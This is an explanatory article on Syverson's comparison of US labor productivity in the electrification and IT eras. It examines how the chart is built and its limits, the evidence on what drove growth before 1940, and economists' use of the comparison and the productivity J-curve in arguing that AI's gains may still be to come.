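# Syverson's comparison of productivity in the electrification and computer eras, and its use in arguments about AI

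## What did Syverson compare in 2013, and what does the chart show?

In *Will History Repeat Itself?* (2013), the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson compared the growth of US labor productivity (output per hour worked) in two periods. The first runs from 1890 to 1940, when electric motors and internal combustion engines spread through the economy. Syverson calls this period electrification in the 2013 abstract and the portable power era in later work. The second is the IT era, from 1970 on, when computers and software spread. In both periods, productivity grew slowly for about 25 years, then quickly for about a decade, then slowly again. In the portable power era, growth then picked up once more before the Second World War.

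In 2013 US productivity growth was in its second slow period of the IT era, and economists disagreed about whether computers had already delivered most of their gains. Productivity growth in the electrification era had picked up again in the 1930s, which was a reason not to rule out further gains from computers. Syverson, with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, later used the same chart in the debate over AI.

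### Productivity and Solow's paradox

Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, are better trained, or produce more with the same equipment and training. To separate the third cause from the other two, economists subtract from output growth the part that growth in measured capital and labor accounts for. They call the remainder growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined inputs.

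Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, break down the growth of labor productivity in US nonfarm businesses, which was 3.06 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. More capital per hour worked contributed 1.22 percentage points and changes in the make-up of the workforce 0.22, leaving 1.62 for total factor productivity (TFP). Because TFP is a remainder, it includes new technology and anything else that the measures of capital and labor miss. Syverson's chart plots labor productivity, so a larger contribution from any of these three sources could make its line steeper.

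Electricity and the computer are standard examples of a general purpose technology, one that has uses across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. One would expect such a technology to raise national productivity, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked in the *New York Times Book Review* that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity data. Economists now call this combination of impressive technology and weak measured growth the productivity paradox, or Solow's paradox. Part of the explanation, according to Byrne and his co-authors, is that computers were still too small a share of the capital stock in 1987 to have added much to overall productivity. Productivity growth did speed up in 1995, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, count as at least a partial resolution.

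### The argument in 2013

The faster growth did not last. Byrne and colleagues estimate that productivity grew 1.56 percent a year from 2004 to 2012, the same rate as from 1974 to 1995. The slowdown began before the financial crisis, so the recession could not fully explain it. Several economists discussed the subject at the American Economic Association's meeting in San Diego in January 2013, and the *International Productivity Monitor* published revised versions of their papers that spring (Sharpe 2013, *Editor's Overview*).

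Robert Gordon (2013), in *U.S. Productivity Growth*, took the gloomy side. He divided the years since 1891 into four blocks and averaged labor productivity growth for the whole economy within each:

- 2.48 percent a year from 1891 to 1972
- 1.32 percent from 1972 to 1996
- 2.48 percent from 1996 to 2004
- 1.35 percent from 2004 to 2011

On this reading, the computer boom briefly interrupted a long period of diminishing returns. Gordon's explanation is that the inventions of the late nineteenth century and their offshoots mattered more than the computer. He likes to ask audiences whether they would rather give up everything invented in the past ten years or running water and indoor toilets. By his count, the inventions that followed 1870 sustained rapid growth for 81 years, compared with eight for the computer.

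Byrne and colleagues conceded much of this. They estimated that making and using IT added 0.77 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth before 1995, 1.50 points from 1995 to 2004, and only 0.64 points afterwards. But they disagreed with Gordon about computer chips. The official price index for microprocessors fell by about half every year until 2007, then more and more slowly until it barely fell in 2012, as if the technology were nearing its limits. Their alternative index fell 36 percent a year from 2006 to 2011. If their index was more accurate, chips were still improving rapidly and the official statistics hid it.

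They concluded that the IT revolution was not over. They forecast that output per hour would grow about 1¾ percent a year, compared with a long-run average of 2¼ percent since 1889. At the forecast rate, output per hour doubles in about 40 years, compared with about 31 at the long-run average. Using low and high values for the model's inputs gave growth rates from 0.88 to 2.82 percent. A more hopeful scenario, in which IT prices fall faster and TFP picks up in the rest of the economy, gave 2.47 percent.

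Syverson's article appeared in the *International Productivity Monitor* in 2013 as a comment on Byrne and colleagues, who cite his comparison in a footnote where they introduce the hopeful scenario. Syverson also discussed what the widening gap between mean and median incomes means for the study of long-run productivity, and whether advances in semiconductor manufacturing still brought matching gains in chip performance.

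### How the chart is built

The 2019 chapter contains an updated version of the chart. Syverson explained how to build it, line by line, in a 2018 talk. The Atlanta Fed, one of the regional banks of the US Federal Reserve, published the transcript. Building the chart takes four steps.

1. Draw output per hour from 1890 to the early 1930s. The figures come from John Kendrick's *Productivity Trends in the United States* (1961), a reconstruction of years in which today's system of national statistics did not exist.
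2. Choose a year in the IT era to stand opposite 1890. Syverson told his audience that he was going to "assume" that this year is 1970. Every other pairing follows from that one, since each year now sits opposite the year 80 years later.
3. Put both lines on one scale. Divide each series by its own value in the year when growth sped up (1915 for Kendrick's, 1995 for the modern one) and multiply by 100. Both lines then pass through 100 at the same point.
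4. Extend the Kendrick line to 1940.

Syverson's 2018 slides, *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, show the chart three times, and only the third version extends the electrification line through the 1930s. The extension comes last so that the audience sees the two lines match before seeing one of them continue.

The table lists the matched years. The growth rates for the IT era are for nonfarm business and come from Byrne and colleagues. The rate for 1933 to 1940 comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

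| Phase | Portable power era | IT era | Labor productivity growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 1890–1915 | 1970–1995 | IT era: 1.56 (from 1974) |
| Fast growth | 1915–1924 | 1995–2004 | IT era: 3.06 |
| Slowdown | 1924–1932 | 2004–2012 | IT era: 1.56 |
| Second wave | 1933–1940 | 2013–2020 (still to come when Syverson wrote) | Portable power era: 2.7 |

Other sources give somewhat different growth rates for the IT era, but they all put the changes of pace at about the same dates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report 2.8 percent a year for 1995 to 2004 and 1.3 percent for 2005 to 2016, and Gordon's figures for the whole economy are lower than those for nonfarm business. The bend in 1995 is easy to see. At 3.06 percent a year, an index of 100 in 1995 reaches about 132 by 2004, compared with about 115 at the earlier pace.

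The argument depends on the last row. "Second wave" here means the renewed rise in productivity growth from 1933 to 1940, and any counterpart to it in the IT era. Two lines on a chart cannot show whether motors and engines produced the 1933–1940 rise, which came as the economy was also recovering from the Great Depression.

### How much of the match is a discovery?

Some of the resemblance comes from the way the chart is drawn, and it helps to go through the choices one at a time.

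The third step, indexing, does not affect growth rates, because dividing a series by a constant changes only its height. It does hide the gap in productivity between the two economies. Output per hour rises about sixfold in 80 years at the long-run average of 2¼ percent a year, yet 1915 and 1995 both appear as 100. The vertical axis is marked in equal steps of 20 index points, so a rise from 60 to 80 (33 percent) covers the same height as a rise from 140 to 160 (14 percent). Readers can therefore misjudge growth rates at the two ends of the chart.

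Comparing the steepness of the two lines is also difficult because statisticians add up an economy's output by valuing goods at the prices of a base year, and the choice of year affects the measured trend. For this reason, Carter, Gartner, Haines and colleagues (2006), in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, advise against joining older and newer US productivity series end to end. Syverson plots each era as a separate line, but the warning still suggests that the dates at which a line bends are more trustworthy than a difference in steepness between the lines.

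The 80-year shift matters far more. Sliding one line along the other can always make one pair of bends coincide, so the exact match between the accelerations of 1915 and 1995 isn't evidence of anything. Syverson has a reason for beginning in 1890, since portable power technologies existed by then and were starting to enter production. The choice of 1970 as the computer's equivalent is harder to explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues date the shift to modern alternating current to about 1889 and the integrated circuit to about 1960. Pairing those two events gives a shift of roughly 70 years, which puts 1915 opposite 1985, a decade before productivity sped up.

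Only the IT era's 25 slow years have a visible beginning in the data. Gordon finds that productivity grew 2.82 percent a year from 1948 to 1972 and 1.55 percent a year from 1972 to 1996, using a slightly different mix of data than for his long-run averages. For the portable power era, Kendrick's figures, as Byrne and colleagues use them, go back only to 1889, so nothing in the chart shows that productivity growth slowed around 1890. The earlier era's "25 years" runs from the start of the data to the first bend in the line, so it is not a second measurement of how long a slow phase lasts.

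Both booms lasted nine years, and no choice of shift could have produced that match. The slowdown after each boom is weaker evidence of similarity, because slower growth follows the end of a boom more or less by definition. The length of the slowdown could not count as a match in 2013 either, because the IT era's slowdown had lasted eight years when the data stopped in 2012, and nobody knew when it would end. The evidence of similarity is therefore the length of one boom in each era, which depends on turning points that the analyst picks after looking at the series. Gordon, for example, dates the recent boom from 1996 and gets eight years.

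Gordon's article is also a useful check because it relies on much the same historical data, including Kendrick's figures for output up to 1929 and hours up to 1948. Gordon averages all the years from 1891 to 1972, which hides Syverson's first boom, the slowdown of the 1920s and the second wave. Neither made an arithmetic error, but comparing 81 good years with eight, as Gordon does, suggests that the computer was a lesser invention, while Syverson's comparison of nine years with nine leaves open what comes next. The end date also matters. Syverson stops at 1940 because, as he told the Atlanta Fed audience, the Second World War "messes up the statistics", while Gordon's long period includes the rapid growth of the quarter century after the war.

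The chart also offers only one completed case, the portable power era, as a guide to the unfinished computer era. A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens, which a forecast needs. *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) covers productivity after the arrival of steam power as well as after electrification and IT, but even three cases would be too few to estimate a rate with much confidence.

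The longer statistical record gives little support to the idea that productivity growth follows a regular rhythm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used US data since 1948 to test whether labor productivity growth over ten years predicts growth over the next ten. It explains less than 1 percent of the variation. An extra percentage point of annual growth in one decade goes with less than a tenth of a point more in the next, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. They use this result against pessimists who project the recent slowdown forward, but it is equally good evidence against predicting a speed-up from the slowdown. Syverson said in the talk that slow growth today does not mean that growth will stay slow or that it will speed up.

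After showing the second wave, Syverson asked whether it meant that a new one was about to start. He answered "No, of course not", and added that this was "not a sunspot theory of technological progress". (Some nineteenth-century economists tried to tie the business cycle to the regular cycle of sunspots.) The 2019 chapter likewise says that the growth of the 1930s is "no guarantee" of a repeat. Syverson gives no date for a second IT wave and does not say that one must come. He claims only that a technology's gains can arrive in more than one wave, so the end of the 1995 to 2004 boom did not prove that the gains from computers were over. One case is enough to support such a modest claim, provided that electric motors and combustion engines did drive both of the earlier accelerations.

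## Did electrification cause the productivity pattern before 1940?

Electric motors probably caused a good part of the manufacturing boom of the 1920s. They are a weaker explanation for the slowdown from 1924 to 1932 and for the second wave from 1933 to 1940, because the Great Depression and the recovery from it also changed productivity in those years.

### From steam engines to electric motors

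The economist Paul David gave the standard account of why electricity took so long to raise productivity in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), an important source for this history, traces how factories carried power from its source to their machines.

Before electricity, a water wheel or steam engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts ran all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop an entire factory. Factories replaced this system in three steps.

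1. From about 1883, some factories used a large electric motor to turn the shafts and left everything else as it was. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. Factories then divided their machines into groups. Each group had a shorter shaft with its own motor.
3. Finally, each machine got its own motor and the shafts disappeared.

The third step brought the largest benefits. Factories could now arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer had to travel back and forth. Buildings could be lighter and single-story, since they no longer had to support heavy shafts. A manager could also stop one department for repairs while the others kept working.

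The shift to electric power in factories took about half a century. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1900. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put the share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. These figures measure the share of power, not the share of factories with electricity. David and Wright give two main reasons for the delay. Companies could rarely profit from scrapping steam engines and shafts that still worked, and electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after 1914 to 1917, when large regional power stations replaced small local ones.

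### The boom of the 1920s

If the gains came from redesigning factories, productivity should have risen fastest once redesign became common, as it did in manufacturing. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and only 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919, then 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

The boom was also broad, as one would expect from a technology that almost any factory could use. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. The amount of capital factories needed for each unit of output had risen in all 17 major industry groups between 1899 and 1909, but in the 1920s it fell in 15 of them. The industries that electrified more tended to save more capital.

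The U.S. labor market also changed. More than a million Europeans a year had immigrated in the decade before 1914. The First World War stopped most of this immigration, and Congress then restricted it in 1921 and 1924. After 1920, the hourly wages of industrial workers, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright treat these labor market changes as a second, largely independent cause of the productivity boom.

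The First World War also makes productivity growth before the 1920s boom look unusually weak. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, estimated TFP growth in 38 sectors of the US economy from 1899 to 1941. TFP fell in 13 of them between 1909 and 1919. In the six sectors where TFP growth had dropped most sharply, growth rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points a year in the 1920s. Some of the acceleration was therefore probably a recovery from wartime disruption.

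Most of this evidence concerns manufacturing, which produced only about a quarter of the economy's output, while Syverson's chart covers the whole economy. The difference matters less for the 1920s than that share suggests. The economic historian Alexander Field (2006), in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, calculated that manufacturing accounted for 83 percent of TFP growth in the private nonfarm economy between 1919 and 1929, so a good explanation of what happened in factories would explain most of that growth.

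A bigger problem is that the chart's fast phase ends in 1924, but the manufacturing boom runs from 1919 to 1929, so half of the boom falls within the chart's slowdown. An average for the decade cannot show whether manufacturing slowed after 1924, but annual data can. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, used a statistical filter to separate the long-run trend in manufacturing labor productivity from the business cycle. They found that trend growth sped up between 1906 and 1924 and then stayed at the higher rate, which suggests that factories' gains from electricity did not run out in 1924.

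### Was the delay due to slow learning or expensive power?

Economists often attribute the delay to the time companies needed to learn how to use electricity. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, tested a simpler explanation, that electricity was at first not worth its cost for most factories.

Fiszbein and colleagues used census data on 142 manufacturing industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. Industries differed in how much power they had needed before electricity arrived, with flour milling and steelmaking among those that had needed a lot. Some areas were close to a hydroelectric plant, whose cheap power could not yet be transmitted far. Fiszbein and colleagues measured how much faster productivity grew in industries that had needed a lot of power than in other industries, and compared this gap in counties within 70 kilometers of a hydroelectric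 plant with the gap in counties farther away. This method removes the effect of anything that helped an industry everywhere, or that helped every industry in a county.

The gains came quickly where power was cheap. The gap was already larger near hydroelectric plants in 1900. By 1920, being near one was associated with 10 percent faster productivity growth in an industry at the 75th percentile of power needs than in one at the 25th. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, nearby industries that needed a lot of power had also invested in more capital per worker and changed the mix of jobs they offered.

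When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, the familiar long delay reappeared. The national figures that David relied on can therefore be right even though individual factories adapted quickly, because for years few factories could buy cheap power. The result is strong evidence against the idea that every factory needed decades to learn. It does not measure electricity's contribution to national growth, because the method captures only differences between industries and places. Some of the gains may also have come from cheaper energy rather than better factories.

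Factory-level data help answer that last question. The US government's factory-level census records for the period no longer exist, so Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used North Carolina state reports instead. The reports cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent.

Electrified mills produced 13 percent more per worker than other mills, but better-run mills may have been quicker to electrify. Damron therefore compared each mill before and after it electrified, using mills that had not electrified as a control. Labor productivity rose by 10 percent and TFP by 9 percent. Cheaper energy is unlikely to explain much of this, because Devine estimated that energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. Extra machines and horsepower also explain little of it. Damron concludes that mills gained mainly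 by reorganizing. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also much more productive than mills that combined it with steam or water power, which fits David's argument that old equipment held factories back.

Damron also found that factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity, as were factories owned by corporations, which could raise money more easily. Mills with steam engines switched more readily than mills with water wheels. David seems to have been right that the largest gains came from redesign. But in both studies, access to power, the cost of conversion and the value of existing equipment were bigger obstacles than slow learning.

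### How much of the growth came from electricity?

A gain of 9 percent per factory is too small to explain the 1920s by itself. Electricity's share of factory power rose by less than 30 percentage points during the decade. If the factories behind that rise each gained 9 percent, manufacturing TFP would have risen by less than 3 percent, but it rose by about 68 percent (5.3 percent a year for ten years). This rough calculation leaves out factories that already had electricity and later gave each machine its own motor, as well as new factories designed around electricity from the start. These could have gained much more than an old cotton mill, but the gap between 3 and 68 percent is very large.

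Industry-level estimates of electricity's effect are larger. According to Damron, work by David and a 2019 paper by Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s to electrification. That would be 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points a year, a large effect for one technology, but at least half of the growth would still have other causes.

David and Wright also cite other countries that adopted electricity as support for their account. They point out that TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. In Japan, it rose from 2.2 percent a year to 4.3 percent in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2 percent.

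Ristuccia and Solomou's 2002 paper broadly agreed, with Germany as the exception. Their later article, *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, adds France and is much more skeptical. Britain, France, Germany and Japan adopted electricity along similar paths, but their productivity grew differently. Trend productivity growth sped up in Britain and Japan over the whole interwar period. French productivity grew quickly in the 1920s and stagnated in the 1930s. German productivity grew 2.8 percent a year from 1925 to 1938, which is not statistically distinguishable from the 2.1 percent of 1886 to 1913.

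Ristuccia and Solomou also compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. The correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in labor productivity was only 0.22, so growth in electricity use accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in productivity growth. Five years during a depression are a poor test of a technology whose benefits come when companies build new factories. The German figures also have a gap from 1914 to 1924. The results still count against any general rule that a country's productivity surges once it has electrified. They are weaker evidence about the United States, where Ristuccia and Solomou do find an acceleration, though a mild one once they remove the large swings of the 1920s and 1930s.

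Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, who compared electrification with IT in 2005, were more confident. In a passage that Ristuccia and Solomou quote, they say that both technologies brought turbulence and lower growth at first and higher growth later, and call the two "manifestations of the same force at work." Ristuccia and Solomou object that Jovanovic and Rousseau judged the later gains by looking at a smoothed line, without a formal test.

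An important difference between the eras is that the gains of the 1920s were spread across manufacturing, while David and Wright note that a few industries produced most of the gains of the 1970s and 1980s. Bakker and colleagues make a similar comparison over longer periods. The industries that produced IT accounted for 54 percent of TFP growth from 1974 to 2012, according to figures they take from Byrne and colleagues. From 1899 to 1941, the sectors behind the period's most famous inventions accounted for about 38 percent.

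That 38 percent is the best available estimate of what the new technologies did for the economy as a whole, but it covers more than electricity and the internal combustion engine. Bakker and colleagues follow Gordon in counting four groups of "great inventions":

- electricity
- the internal combustion engine and what it made possible, including supermarkets
- chemicals and pharmaceuticals
- entertainment, communication and information

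Much of the 38 percent comes from wholesale and retail trade, which Bakker and colleagues include because it benefited from cars and trucks. Without trade, the share falls to 21 percent. Electricity and engines alone must therefore account for less than 38 percent, at least before counting their effects on other sectors. The three sectors that added most to TFP growth were trade, railroads and farming. None of these looks like a new industry, although tractors and electricity also helped farmers.

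Better education also raised labor productivity. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 enrolled in high school rose from 11 percent in 1900 to 68 percent in 1938. Bakker and colleagues attribute 26 percent of labor productivity growth between 1899 and 1941 to a more productive workforce, 14 percent to more capital and 60 percent to TFP. If the great inventions produced 38 percent of TFP growth, they produced about 23 percent of labor productivity growth, plus whatever came from investment in motors, trucks and similar equipment.

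### The Depression and the second wave

In a slump, companies keep more workers and machines than they need, so measured productivity falls. When orders return, companies can produce much more without adding workers and machines in proportion, so productivity grows quickly even if technology has not changed. Economists therefore prefer to measure productivity growth from one peak of the business cycle to the next.

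The Depression made the chart's slowdown of 1924 to 1932 look deeper and its second wave look steeper, because the slowdown ends and the second wave starts near the bottom of the Depression. According to Bakker and colleagues, a 2011 study by Robert Inklaar and co-authors found that manufacturing TFP fell between 1929 and 1933 mainly because workers and machines were idle. From 1933 to 1937, TFP grew much faster than technology improved, as companies put these workers and machines back to work. The Depression cannot explain the whole slowdown, which began five years before the crash of 1929.

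Technical progress still continued. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, Field (2003) avoided most of the problem by comparing 1929 with 1941, when unemployment was again below 10 percent but the country had not yet fully mobilized for war. TFP in the private nonfarm economy grew 2.31 percent a year over that period, compared with 2.02 percent from 1919 to 1929 and 1.29 percent from 1941 to 1948.

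Bakker and colleagues dispute the claim in the title of Field's article. They gave more weight to rising education and measured capital differently, which lowers estimated TFP growth for 1929 to 1941 from 2.27 to 1.86 percent a year in the private economy including farms. That is below the rates for 1948 to 1960 (1.98 percent) and 1960 to 1973 (2.21 percent). They also reject a later adjustment by Field, which raised the figure for the 1930s on the grounds that the economy had not fully recovered by 1941. Wages and prices were rising quickly that year, which suggests that little spare capacity remained. But even their lower estimate makes 1929 to 1941 the fastest period of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941, so the second wave was more than a rebound.

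Factory electrification was not its main source. Manufacturing's share of TFP growth fell from 83 percent in the 1920s to 48 percent in the Depression years, by Field's estimate, and TFP in manufacturing grew only half as fast as before. Progress had spread to other parts of the economy:

- **Electric utilities:** TFP growth rose from 2.5 percent a year in the 1920s to 5.6 percent between 1929 and 1941.
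- **Railroads:** TFP growth rose from 1.6 to 2.9 percent a year, mostly because railroads organized their work better while their capital shrank.
- **Chemicals:** Companies developed nylon, Teflon and other new materials. The number of people working in industrial research almost tripled between 1933 and 1940.
- **Roads:** The value of streets and highways rose from 6.5 percent of private fixed capital in 1929 to 10.7 percent in 1941, which made trucks and cars more useful.

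The internal combustion engine is therefore a more likely cause of the second wave than electric motors in factories. Syverson's later name for the period, the "portable power era", fits it better than "electrification".

By a rough estimate, the recovery might explain up to half of the chart's second wave, when labor productivity grew 2.7 percent a year. Field's later work, as Bakker and colleagues report it, implies that TFP rises by about 0.9 percent for each percentage point that unemployment falls. Unemployment fell from about 25 percent in 1933 to 14.6 percent in 1940, which would have added about 1.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The recovery's true share is probably smaller, because the chart shows labor productivity rather than TFP, and capital per hour worked tends to fall as people return to work.

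Bakker and colleagues provide the best estimate of the new technologies' contribution, covering 1929 to 1941. They estimate that the great inventions contributed 45 percent of TFP growth, or 0.84 percentage points a year. Without wholesale and retail trade, the share is 18 percent, or about 0.3 points. Including possible benefits to other sectors, which are hard to measure, it could be 55 percent, or about 1 point. Growth in the second wave was 2.7 percent a year, so the great inventions account for between about a tenth and two-fifths of it. They include chemicals, film and the telephone as well as electricity and engines.

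## How is the comparison used to argue that AI's gains are still to come?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that productivity often grows slowly in the years before a major technology's gains appear, so slow growth does not show that AI will disappoint. They use Syverson's chart as one historical example. They later added a separate argument, the productivity J-curve, about investment that official statistics miss. The J-curve is easy to confuse with the chart, but it does not explain the slowdown in the middle of the chart.

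### From computers to AI

Syverson drew the chart in 2013 to make a point about computers. By 2015 Brynjolfsson was showing a version of it in slides that the Philadelphia Fed published. The slides also quote economists who thought growth had slowed for good, although they were writing around 1940, at the end of the second wave of productivity growth. One complained that no invention since early in the century matched the railroad, the telephone, electric power or the automobile in scope.

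Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the chart to AI in a working paper of November 2017, which became the 2019 chapter. They wanted to explain a new paradox. Error rates on a standard image-recognition test had fallen from over 30 percent in 2010 to less than 5 percent in 2016, about as low as a person's. But US productivity growth had fallen by more than half after 2004, and growth had also slowed in 28 of 29 other countries with comparable data. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office cut its ten-year forecast for US productivity growth from 1.8 to 1.5 percent a year.

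### Four explanations for the paradox

Hopes for AI could be false. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and that in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected researchers to solve most of the problem of creating AI "within a generation". They accept that AI could disappoint again but think it is too early to conclude that it will.

Mismeasurement is another possible explanation for the slowdown. People spend hours a day on free apps that add little to measured output. But many of the benefits of earlier inventions also went unmeasured, so this explanation works only if the errors suddenly grew around 2004. Syverson told the Atlanta Fed audience that the evidence did not fit this explanation. For example, productivity growth did not slow more in countries where digital goods matter more to the economy.

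The gains could also be real but concentrated in a few companies that waste much of them competing with each other. Two of the most profitable early uses of AI were targeting online ads and automated trading, where one company's gain is often another's loss. The productivity gap between leading and average companies has widened. Syverson found it plausible that such contests waste $30 billion a year in the United States, but not the $3 trillion in annual output he estimated was lost to the slowdown.

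Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the fourth explanation, implementation lags, and give two reasons for these lags. Companies need time to accumulate enough of the new equipment to affect national figures. Computers reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5 percent, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Companies must also change how they work. In a 2003 study by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, the productivity benefits of a company's IT investment peaked after about seven years. Online shopping took longer still, growing from 0.2 percent of US retail sales in 1999 to nearly 10 percent almost two decades later, although many people had predicted its importance from the start.

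This explanation is attractive because it allows both the technologists and the statisticians to be right. But a delay explains only why AI had not yet raised productivity growth by 2017, not why growth fell after 2004. When the moderator of the talk asked about the worldwide slowdown, Syverson cited both the delay and the end of the first wave of gains from IT. Gordon gives a similar account of the IT boom but does not expect a second one.

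Syverson also said that a great new technology "actually implies a period of slow productivity growth preceding it". But slow growth does not imply that a great technology is coming, because it would also precede a technology that turned out to be useless. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore need separate evidence that growth can recover and that AI is powerful enough to help.

### Can growth recover?

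To show that a slow decade need not lead to another, they rely on their finding that one decade's labor productivity growth barely predicts the next. The line they fitted to the data is:

growth over the next ten years = 1.949 + 0.0857 × growth over the previous ten years

The line predicts growth of 2.06 percent a year after a decade at 1.3 percent, and 2.19 percent after a decade at 2.8 percent. Its prediction is always close to the postwar average of about 2 percent. The predicted rise from 1.3 percent is therefore not based on AI or a second wave.

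The evidence is weaker than the regression's 50 observations suggest, because they overlap and there are fewer than seven separate decades between 1948 and 2016. The standard error of the coefficient is 0.177, so the true value could be slightly negative or as high as about 0.4. The data give no good reason to expect slow growth to last, but they cannot rule out a tendency for it to persist.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made simple estimates of how much AI itself could raise productivity. About 3.5 million Americans drove vehicles for a living in 2016, out of 122 million private-sector workers. If self-driving vehicles cut the number of drivers to 1.5 million, 120 million people could produce what 122 million had produced before. Output per worker would rise 1.7 percent, or 0.17 percent a year if the change took a decade. Replacing 60 percent of the 2.2 million workers in large call centers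 would add about 0.1 percent a year.

Syverson told the Atlanta Fed audience that six to eight such examples would close the gap left by the slowdown. That seems too few, because the two examples average about 0.14 points a year and growth had fallen by 1.5 points, so it would take about 11. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect the larger gains to come from further inventions that AI makes possible, as a general purpose technology should. Cheap self-driving vehicles, for instance, could move more shopping to home delivery and free up land now used for parking.

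The chart then adds one case in which productivity growth went from slow to fast twice while the same technologies were spreading.

### Is AI a second wave of IT or a new technology?

Anyone using the chart as a guide to AI has to decide where AI belongs on it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave this open in their 2019 chapter. They write of "a new wave of AI and associated technologies", or "if one prefers, a second wave of IT-based technology", and these two readings place AI decades apart on the chart.

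If AI is a second wave of IT, it corresponds to the faster productivity growth of 1933 to 1940. The chart shifts the dates by 80 years, so the faster growth should have arrived between 2013 and 2020. Someone who held this view in 2017 could expect gains very soon.

If AI is a new general purpose technology, its arrival corresponds to that of portable power around 1890, and about 25 years of slow productivity growth come first. If AI's equivalent of 1890 was 2016, when computers had caught up with people at labeling photos, the fast phase would begin in 2041. The exact date means little, because any starting year is debatable and the earlier era's 25 slow years are counted only from where the data begin. But on this view, a productivity boom in the 2020s would come earlier than the historical pattern suggests.

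Other writers also disagree about how to classify AI. Conversable Economist's *Will Artificial Intelligence Recharge Economic Growth* (2017), a blog post about the working paper, describes AI as another stage of the computer age. Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) suggests that AI may be a separate general purpose technology, comparable to steam or electricity, whose full effects will take time.

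Syverson has used both descriptions. In his 2018 talk at the Atlanta Fed, he called AI the next general purpose technology when explaining why it had not yet raised productivity. A few minutes later, when he showed the second wave on the chart, he called AI "the second coming of IT". In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, he called it "plausibly the newest general purpose technology".

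The two descriptions support different parts of the argument. A long delay is easiest to explain if AI is new, while the second wave of the 1930s is a relevant precedent only if AI continues something older. A position between the two is also reasonable. AI uses computers, networks and data that many companies already have, so its delay could be shorter than electricity's. How much shorter depends on how much new equipment and reorganization AI requires, which a chart of past productivity cannot show.

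### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018; final version published in a journal in 2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson make a different argument, about measurement. The name comes from international trade, where a country's trade balance can worsen just after its currency falls and improve later, tracing a J.

Suppose a company pays some of its staff to reorganize its work around AI. The reorganization will be useful for years, like a new office building. Statisticians would count the building as output, but they mostly do not count the reorganization. They do count the hours the staff spent on it, so measured productivity is too low.

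Later, the new organization helps the company produce more. Statisticians never recorded it as capital, so they attribute the extra output to TFP and overstate TFP growth. Economists use the term "intangible capital" for lasting assets of this sort, such as new business processes and trained staff.

Under some simplifying assumptions, the correction is:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of intangible investment − growth of the capital stock)

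Here η (eta) is the share of total output that is uncounted intangible investment. One assumption is that intangible capital grows at the same rate as measured capital.

An invented example shows both halves of the curve. Let η be 5 percent and measured TFP growth 1 percent.

- **Early years:** Intangible investment grows 20 percent a year and the capital stock 4 percent. True growth is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (20 − 4) = 1.75 percent, so the official figure is too low.
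- **Later years:** Intangible investment stops growing, while the capital stock grows 6 percent. True growth is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (0 − 6) = 0.65 percent, so the official figure is too high.

The error depends heavily on how fast intangible investment is growing. A large but steady amount causes little error, because the output and input that statisticians miss roughly cancel out.

### Using stock prices to find hidden capital

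Intangible capital does not appear in most accounts, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it from stock prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect unrecorded assets.

They tested this on listed US companies from 1962 to 2017. A dollar of ordinary recorded assets added about $1 to a company's market value. A dollar of accumulated research and development (R&D) added between $2 and $3 in their simpler comparisons, which suggests at least a dollar of hidden capital alongside it. But R&D spending has grown steadily for decades, so correcting for this hidden capital lowers the level of TFP in 2017 by only 1.6 percent.

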